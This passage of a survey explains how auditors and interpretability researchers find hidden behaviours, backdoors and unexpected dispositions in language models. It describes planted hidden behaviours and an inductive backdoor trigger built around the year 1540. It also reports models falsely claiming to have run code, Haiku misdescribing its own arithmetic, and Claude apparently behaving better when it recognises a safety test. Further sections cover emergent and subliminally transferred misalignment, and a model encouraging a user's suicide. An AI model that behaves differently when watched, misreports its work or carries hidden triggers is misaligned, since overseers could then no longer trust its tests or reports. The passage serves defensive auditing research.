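A model might learn its planted behaviour quickly just because the new examples resemble the ones used to plant it. Kane and colleagues reduced this risk by training seven AuditBench models, in versions built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, on related behaviours instead. For example, the model trained to oppose AI regulation got examples that dismissed safety checks and urged companies to deploy AI quickly. All seven models learned the related behaviour more easily than the original Qwen did, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the trainable weights could change. These models had been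 trained on conversations and then with KTO, the combination on which most AuditBench tools had failed. However, the researchers had chosen the seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly. They also knew which behaviour to test for in each model, while the AuditBench investigator did not.

They also tried the method on two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B sometimes writes as though it were distressed after several turns of conversation. When the researchers trained it on distressed replies to puzzles, it recovered most of the full-training score with 15% to 25% of the trainable weights, which for these larger models are a small adapter added to the network. Two similar models from other developers did not recover most of the score with that share. In a comparison with control behaviours, 5% of the adapter's weights was enough for Gemma to learn distress,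 but it needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence.

The other case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. The researchers' own test prompts did not produce these false claims, but a large automated search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that did. That search had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights trained, the recovered score was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

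The Qwen result is weaker evidence than the Gemma result because it has no comparison with other models. False claims about code might be easier for any language model to learn than anger or drug recommendations, which safety training usually discourages. Dividing by the full-training score removes some of this difference but perhaps not all.

The auditor must already suspect the behaviour, since she needs examples of it. Each set of examples tests for one behaviour and perhaps similar ones, though nobody knows how similar they must be. A positive result also doesn't identify the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one that is absent, and they have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

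*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) also requires the auditor to name a suspected intention, but can test for it using only a model's replies. The suspect model had secret instructions to want to harm the user while acting helpfully, and a filter removed any reply that looked wrong. Amram scored the remaining replies using the version of the model from before its chatbot training, calculating how probable each reply was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description. With samples of 30 replies, the harmful version's sample scored higher than an ordinary version's 94% of the time. Two chatbots asked which instructions had produced the replies did no better than guessing. The intention was in the instructions and not in the weights, although Amram found that some of the signal remained after another model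 was trained on the replies.

### What a failed search is worth

Suppose that one in five models has a hidden behaviour of the kind planted in AuditBench, and that an audit finds such a behaviour 58% of the time. Suppose also that the audit never gives a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 200 have a hidden behaviour. The audit finds it in 116 of them and misses it in 84. It also finds nothing in the 800 clean models. The chance that a model has a hidden behaviour even though the audit found nothing is therefore

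84 / (84 + 800) ≈ 9.5%.

The failed search lowered the risk of a hidden behaviour from 20% to 9.5%. With the 22.2% detection rate for the hardest models in AuditBench, the risk would have fallen only to about 16%. To bring it down to 1%, an audit would have to find 96% of hidden behaviours.

Repeating the audit helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. With plain chat, the investigator found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and the dislike of AI regulation in one of 16. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, two failures would reduce the risk to about 4%. But if an audit always found the same 58% of behaviours and never found the rest, a second failure would add no information, and the risk would stay at 9.5%. The auditor would probably learn more by switching to a tool with different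 weaknesses, as Petri's success with the model that agreed with mistaken users suggests.

The 20% in this example is an assumption, and an auditor would have to estimate it for the model she is auditing. The detection rate is also uncertain outside the benchmark, because nobody has measured it for behaviours that arise without being planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviours emerged more diffusely in training, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and fairly readable part of what a network represents.

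## Computations and knowledge found inside normally trained networks

When nobody has planted a function in a network, researchers have no known answer to compare their findings with. They have to propose an explanation of what happens inside the network, then test it, usually by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. One of the most complete explanations is of a very small network that does a single kind of arithmetic.

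### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

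Nobody told the network how to add. By studying its weights and activations, the researchers worked out that it uses this method:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. It combines the two numbers' cosines and sines to get those of the total angle, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
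3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). If c is right, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1.
4. It does this for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the results, and gives the answer with the highest total.

With k = 14, and leaving out whole turns, the angle of 100 is 140.2° and the angle of 50 is 70.1°. They add up to 210.3°, the angle of 37. The rule in step 2 gives its cosine as (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) ≈ −0.864. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 100 + 50 if all five frequencies count equally, though in the real network some count more than others.

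| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

One frequency is not enough. With k = 14, the angle for 45 is only 3.2° from the angle for 37, so 45 scores 0.998 and a little noise could make it outscore 37. The other frequencies separate the two answers.

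Several checks support this explanation. A weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. Without the ten activation directions that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than random guessing.

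The network took a long time to learn this method. Within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), it had memorised the training problems but still got most others wrong. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden late improvement grokking.

To find out what had happened in between, Nanda and colleagues calculated a "restricted loss", which keeps only the five frequencies in the network's output scores, and an "excluded loss", which removes those frequencies and measures performance on the training problems.

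| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period, the network relied increasingly on rotation for the training problems, so removing the five frequencies did more and more damage. Its memorised answers still worsened its performance on new problems. The sum of the squared weights also fell, which suggests that weight decay drove the change, because rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation. Test accuracy rose only when the network lost the memorised answers.

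For about 8,000 epochs, the ability to add was growing in the weights, but the test score did not show it. However, both of the new measures use only the network's output scores on all 12,769 problems. An inspector with grey-box access could have calculated them if she had known which five frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies because they had already analysed the finished network. They had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

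### Equal answers from different algorithms

Another network that adds perfectly may work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two networks trained on the same task, with 59 in place of 113. One was a standard transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention, which normally controls how much information moves between tokens, so that it gave every token the same weight. Both networks got every problem right.

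The standard network used rotation, which the researchers call the Clock algorithm. The other network used what they call the Pizza algorithm. On an ordinary clock face, this algorithm would add two hours by finding the point midway between them. For example, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both equal 1 on a clock, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the same line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each possible sum has its own line, so the line nearest the midpoint gives the answer. Together, the lines cut the face into slices, like a pizza.

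This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards 0 when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle, but it is the same for every answer c. The right answer therefore still gets the highest score on each circle and in the sum over several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b.

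An inspector who tried all 59 × 59 = 3,481 problems would get the same answers from both networks, because they compute the same function. She could still tell them apart by their full output scores. On a scale where 0 means that the right answer's score depends entirely on the difference between a and b, and 1 means that it does not depend on that difference at all, the value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

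Many of the networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones placed numbers on circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the others largely unexplained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions differ less deeply than they appear to, and that a single, more abstract algorithm covers them. Even if that is right, an inspector who understood one network in detail would still have to check whether the same explanation held for the next.

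The difference matters more if someone later changes the weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by picking their favourites from 15 at a time. The researchers started the other from random weights in the same architecture and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull.

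Each neuron's activations can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures were symmetrical from the early layers on, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network was a patchwork with no symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network might make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing any weight in the trained network only distorted the picture.

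The outputs of the unaltered networks cannot reveal this difference, because it concerns what the networks would compute after a change. Kumar and colleagues argue that language models may be disorganised in the same way, which would make it harder for them to generalise and learn. Their evidence is thin. In one example, GPT-3 gave the right total for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, in all three attempts at each. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the skull networks show that networks with the same correct outputs can be organised differently inside. The skull comparison also uses an unusual network as its standard, since few networks come from years of selection by people looking for interesting variations.

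### Rhymes and sums in a language model

For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built an approximate copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million "features", components that people can often label with a concept. They used the copy to trace which features led to a particular output. Because the copy was imperfect, they then tested their explanations by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

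Researchers asked the language model Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, so it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which set up the comparison.

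When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led to "habit". They could also steer it toward "green" by changing the activations at the line break, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the new line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan or their method missed some plans. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples favour cases where the method worked. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several other language models and describes planning mechanisms similar to Haiku's.

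To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two sets of features in parallel. One set estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model described the standard pencil-and-paper method instead and wrote that it had "carried the 1".

The features for adding a 6 and a 9 were also active in other settings. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with those for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the features helped produce the answer. Other models may add differently. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, reports that Llama 3.1 8B has a general-purpose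 addition module that works on numbers arranged in circles.

Haiku explained its own arithmetic incorrectly, but nothing suggests that it was lying. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process. Nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method, so an inspector who asks a model how it does something may get an answer that has little to do with how it works.

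### Concepts the model is ready to mention

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model could put into words but has not yet mentioned. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has four steps:

1. Take the activations at one layer for one token. These form a long list of numbers, h.
2. Calculate how a small change in h would alter the final layer, at that token and at all later ones.
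3. Average this effect over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. The result is a table of numbers, J, which captures what the activations tend to make the model write in general, not just in one context.
4. Multiply h by J, then apply the model's own last step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score.

The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The method also links each vocabulary token to a direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the patterns that can be built from a few of these directions, usually at most 25.

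The researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the readout included that word. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

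To test whether any part of the activations that represents rugby would have the same effect, the researchers recorded the activations that went with a concept and split them into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, while equally large changes to the part outside succeeded in only 5%. When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the 5% fell to zero.

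The lens can also detect computation that does not appear in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the readout changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In such tests, the target concept almost never appeared in the readout without an instruction. It appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it, and most often when the model was told to think about it.

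The model can use information that the lens misses, so an empty readout does not show that it lacks a concept. When asked to continue a story in the past tense, the model chose the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place, though it had used the tense both times.

The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the total variation in activations, and readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly unintelligible. The basic lens also handles only concepts that correspond to a single token. It is designed to detect what the model could put into words, so it may miss anything else that affects behaviour.

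The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for speech and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they discussed the work with one of its authors before publication and that the team added findings partly in response to their questions.

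### Facts that models recognise but rarely produce

A model may also store a fact that it could put into words but almost never does. To compare scores based on activations with scores based on outputs, Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

For example, they asked Google's Gemma 2 9B who makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. Of the six answers they compared, two were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

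| How the answers get their scores | K |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | 3/8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2/8 |
| Probability that the model replies "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5/8 |
| A probe that reads the model's activations | 8/8 |

The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The probe nevertheless ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

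The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It compared Gemma with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on outputs. This is a relative difference, so if the best output score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

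Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than the other two output scores, which explains why Llama's gap was so small. Some of the knowledge a model fails to show when answering a question therefore appears when someone asks it to check a suggested answer.

For 9% of the questions, the probe's top-ranked answer was a correct one that the model had never written and that the researchers had added to the list. This fell to 7.2% when they counted only questions for which the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Some of these successes could be luck, since a probe that guessed at random would rank the correct answer first one time in ten if the model had given only nine different wrong answers, or one time in 100 if it had given 99.

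When the researchers used the probe to select among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing, so the probe could identify many correct answers that the models' sampling had not produced.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

A common objection to probes is that they may find information the network doesn't use, like the record of paper forms in the loan network's neuron B. A probe might also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

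Gekhman and colleagues guard fairly well against the possibility that the probe learned the facts itself instead of reading them from the model. Their probe is a simple linear classifier, and they trained it on different questions from those in the test. It could not have learned who makes the Volvo B58 from examples about other products, so unless the wording of the question gave the answer away, that information came from the model's weights. Their results support the claim that the weights store more facts than the model expresses. But the researchers did not test whether changing the activations would change the model's answers, so the results do not show that the model uses these facts when it writes a wrong answer, let alone that it withholds them.

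Intervening on a model's activations can show whether the model uses the information a probe finds there. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It correctly answered "Austin", and features for "Texas" were active as it did so. A probe might find Texas there merely because Dallas and Texas often appear together. But when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended at least partly on which state the activations represented.

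The experiments on planned rhymes, on the J-space and on removing the five frequencies from the addition network all pass the same kind of test. Zhong and colleagues altered how their networks represented numbers, and Kumar and colleagues altered weights. Such changes show how a network is organised, but not whether it uses a particular piece of information.

Gurnee and colleagues' results also show that the objection can be right. About 93% of the variation in a concept's activations lay outside the J-space. A probe might well have read the concept from that part, but changing it hardly affected what the model reported. The model may still use that part for something else.

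Interventions can also give misleading results. To switch Haiku from giving antonyms to giving synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. A change that large might produce a computation that never occurs in ordinary use. Comparing changes of equal size, as Gurnee and colleagues did, partly reduces this concern, because changes that merely disrupt the network should have similar effects.

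### Explaining an output and finding a hidden function

Much of this research explains behaviour that is already visible. For example, a complete account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 does not reveal a new ability. The same methods also uncover abilities that were not known before, so the two kinds of finding are easy to confuse.

| Finding | What ordinary outputs show | Does the network use it? |
|---|---|---|
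| Rotation in the finished addition network | Correct sums, but not the method | Yes |
| Rotation before test accuracy rises | Wrong answers to most new problems | Yes, on the training problems |
| "Rabbit" at the line break | The rhyme, but not when the model settled on it | Yes |
| 3² − 2 during copying | Only the copied sentence | Not for the copying, as far as anyone can tell |
| Facts that the model never writes | Wrong answers | Unknown |

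The distress in Gemma and the false claims about running code in Qwen are another kind of case, because they appear in outputs once someone finds the right prompts.

People usually fear functions that affect behaviour while the outputs suggest something else. Gurnee and colleagues found a possible case in safety tests of Claude. The readout sometimes contained words such as "fake" or "fictional" even when the model had written nothing of the kind, which suggested that it had recognised the situation as a test. Removing the corresponding directions sometimes led to malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. The removal may have damaged something else that kept the model's behaviour in check. If it did not, the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, and its test results would overstate how well it behaves when it sees no sign of one.

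## Dispositions that training produces unasked

Haiku learned to plan its rhymes without being taught to, which is not very surprising, because planning helps a model predict verse. Training has also given models habits that a careful reader of the training data would not have expected. Some appeared in fine-tuning experiments, and others in models that companies had already released.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

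In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can acquire another's preferences from data that has nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment in four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it in its system prompt that it loves cats. They can also fine-tune the trait into it.
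2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as requests to continue a list of numbers.
3. Researchers fine-tune a "student" model on these requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for instance by asking for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 answers from each teacher. They kept only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and the students never saw the teacher's system prompt. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal is. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in as many as 97.9%, though the figure varied enormously with the set-up.

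Ordinary prose can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's paraphrases of existing text, after strict filters had removed any that changed the meaning. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it. For eagles, the rises were 11.1 and 12.8 points. The content of the text apparently made little difference, so a developer who reads or filters such data for content would miss the problem. She might still catch it by recording which model wrote the data and testing that model.

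### Why a shared starting point matters

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a simpler version of the experiment, using a small image network with two sets of outputs. One set classifies handwritten digits. The other set, the "ghost" outputs, has no task, but it changes as the teacher learns to classify digits because both sets depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to reproduce the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. It picks up some of the teacher's ability to classify digits without ever seeing a digit, a label or the teacher's digit scores.

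Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The teacher's visible outputs then change by about Jd, where J is a table of how fast each output changes as each weight rises. The student now takes one step of gradient descent to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With a step size η, its weights move by

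s = η × Jᵀ(Jd).

To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two movements together weight by weight and add up the results:

d · s = η × |Jd|².

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves partly in the same direction as the teacher whenever the visible outputs have changed. If the teacher took a small gradient step that lowered its loss on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

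A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting weights matter. In both the teacher and the student, a and b start at 0. The model's liking for cats equals a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Training raises the teacher's a to 0.1, so its a + b is also 0.1. To match this, gradient descent raises the student's a and b equally, to 0.05 each. The student now writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half its liking for cats. In a student with different starting weights, the numbers might instead depend on b − a. Matching the teacher would then lower a to −0.05, and the student would like cats less than before.

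The theorem covers only a small first step of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that real training takes many steps, and later ones need not follow the teacher. As the teacher moves further from its starting point, its outputs become more distinctive, but the student can also match them through changes unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher that only has a system prompt keeps its original weights. To explain that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's answers builds the same shift into the student. In the paper's measurements, number lists from a teacher with this prompt pushed a model's activations in that direction slightly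 more than ordinary lists did. Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends on the tokens where the teacher and student would have produced different outputs, and that it disappeared when those tokens were excluded from training.

Subliminal learning is most consistent when both models derive from the same original model, as these explanations would suggest. Attempts to pass traits between models with different originals have had mixed results.

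### A trigger that nobody chose

Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small adapter. For each table of weights, the adapter learns two narrow tables whose product is added to the original. The shorter dimension of these tables, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. At rank 8, an adapter for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

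The students' preferences depended on the system prompt. The next table shows how often the wolf-loving teacher's students, all with rank-32 adapters, mentioned wolves. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts differ only in the names of the model and its maker.

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
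| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The 19.9% in the top row is probably an effect of the ChatGPT prompt, since students trained with an empty prompt scored almost the same. The student in the bottom row has a trigger that nobody intended. A tester who used Qwen's usual prompt would see it mention wolves in fewer than 1% of its answers and might conclude that training had reduced its preference for them.

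Much of the effect depended on the model's name in the prompt. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else removed it. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing raised the figure for wolves from 50.4% to 74.4%, for no obvious reason.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also found no effect with full fine-tuning in three models. It found none with plain gradient descent either, even though the loss fell about as low as with the Adam optimizer.

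*Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes part of this. It cites Feng, who found the effect at every rank after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. In the paper's own version, which shifts the teacher's activations directly, the effect does not strictly require an optimizer like Adam. Neither result shows that preferences transfer under full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

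If the effect is fragile, developers are less likely to pass on a trait by accident, but a test that finds no trait is also weaker evidence that none exists, because a different prompt might have revealed one. The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how training on data from a teacher with one of 30 traits affected the other traits, and found recurring clusters of related traits. A tester who checks only for the teacher's trait could therefore miss a related one.

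### Emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Steering* cites two studies in which students became measurably misaligned, meaning they behaved in ways their developers would not want. Misalignment can also spread from one task to others within a single model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in settings unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

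The fine-tuning examples fit the lesson "behave badly" just as well as "write insecure code", which is the lesson a reader of the data would expect the model to learn. Amram calls one popular explanation of why the model learns the broader lesson the Persona Selection Model. According to this explanation, a model has to learn how many different kinds of people and characters behave in order to predict text during pretraining. Later training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant. Examples in which the assistant writes insecure code are evidence that it is a different sort of character, one that would probably misbehave elsewhere too.

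Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied what happens during narrow fine-tuning. The damage was broad but uneven, so a model might answer one test question badly and another well. The researchers tried several learning schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A test question's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted how well the model would answer it afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and test questions in similar ways.

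This similarity could arise because training changed the model's character, which affects every answer, or because the two kinds of question share much of the same machinery. The result therefore does not establish the persona account, but it does suggest that emergent misalignment is partly predictable. A developer who recorded a model's activations before fine-tuning might be able to tell which questions to test most carefully afterwards.

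### Triggers that no training example contains

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) describes backdoors in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the fine-tuning data. The model learns both by generalising from a pattern in the examples.

For example, a company might fine-tune a model to answer in the style of whichever monarch ruled England in the year given in the prompt, using training examples from 1600, 1700 and 1850. If the model has learned the rule and retains some history from pretraining, a prompt with the year 1540 may lead it to answer in the style of Henry VIII and recommend beheading people. The company could search its training examples for "1540" or for executions and find nothing.

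An attacker could choose the examples with 1540 in mind, or the company could create the trigger without noticing. Either way, the Microsoft scanner described earlier would probably miss it, because the scanner relies on memorised examples that contain the trigger, and none of these examples do. The auditor would have to think of the rule and then work out what it implies for cases outside the data.

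### Tokens that a model never learned

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) accidentally found triggers in released models that had arisen from a gap in the training data. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. While studying the embeddings in OpenAI's GPT models, they kept finding odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", near the centre of all the embeddings. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, it output "distribute". An older model, davinci-instruct-beta, responded to similar requests with evasions, ominous jokes and insults, including "You're a jerk."

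Rumbelow and Watkins then asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of these. About 241 of the 374 were fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "bsite", which it repeated as "website". The researchers classed the other 133 or so as "truly weird". By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT.

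Readers of the LessWrong version of the post, *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, helped find the cause. Several of the strings were usernames of people who had posted huge numbers of comments on a Reddit forum where members count upwards together. The names apparently appeared often enough in the text used to choose the vocabulary to get their own tokens. Later filtering probably removed most of those comments, so the tokens almost never appeared in the model's training data.

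*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used this explanation to find such tokens in other models. In many models, if a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding stays near its small starting value, or weight decay shrinks it towards zero, as it would have shrunk a₂ in the loan network. Land and Bartolo therefore listed the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked least trained. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% even after a prompt designed to make the model repeat it.

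OLMo's training data is public, and its embeddings closely tracked how often each token appeared in that data. The method confirmed 175 under-trained tokens among 993 candidates. A test of all 49,575 tokens found 191, so the candidates had included about 92% of them. Across the models tested, confirmed under-trained tokens usually made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary but different training text, had 200, while the largest GPT-2 tested had 67.

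A person chatting with one of these models would probably never type one of these tokens. An inspector with access to the weights can find most of them quickly, but only because someone first noticed the odd behaviour and others worked out the cause.

### Strange answers to ordinary questions

Ordinary questions can also trigger strange behaviour. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open-weight models for harmful or bizarre replies to a single message. They used two methods. One used the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a chosen behaviour, and the other generated and tested prompts in bulk. The researchers collected over 175,000 transcripts and grouped them into more than 1,300 patterns.

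Some of the behaviours are merely odd, such as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Others are dangerous. The model Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged a seriously ill user to end his life to spare his family the expense. The same search also found the false claims about running code that Kane and colleagues later used to test their fine-tuning method.

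A language model judged the replies by answering a list of yes-or-no questions about each one. Automated searches tend to exploit mistakes in such lists. An early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as recommending self-harm. The researchers therefore had people check samples of the results, and revised each list until the model's judgments consistently matched those of the people checking.

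Some behaviours appear in 1% of replies to a given prompt, and others in almost all of them. At a 1% rate, even a tester with the right prompt would need to send it about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. The catalogue does not show how often ordinary users get these replies, because the search was designed to find them.

Commercial models have similar problems. Anthropic describes queries that a real user might type, without trying to trick the model, that cause it to seriously breach its intended character. These breaches are too rare for standard tests to catch but common enough to appear when millions of people use a model. A volunteer-run list, *Rare LLM behaviours*, includes a milder oddity, the tendency of OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 to use goblins and gremlins in metaphors.

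Chowdhury and colleagues have no good explanation yet for the Russian answer or the encouragement of suicide. The causes might be in the pretraining text, later training, or the random seed.

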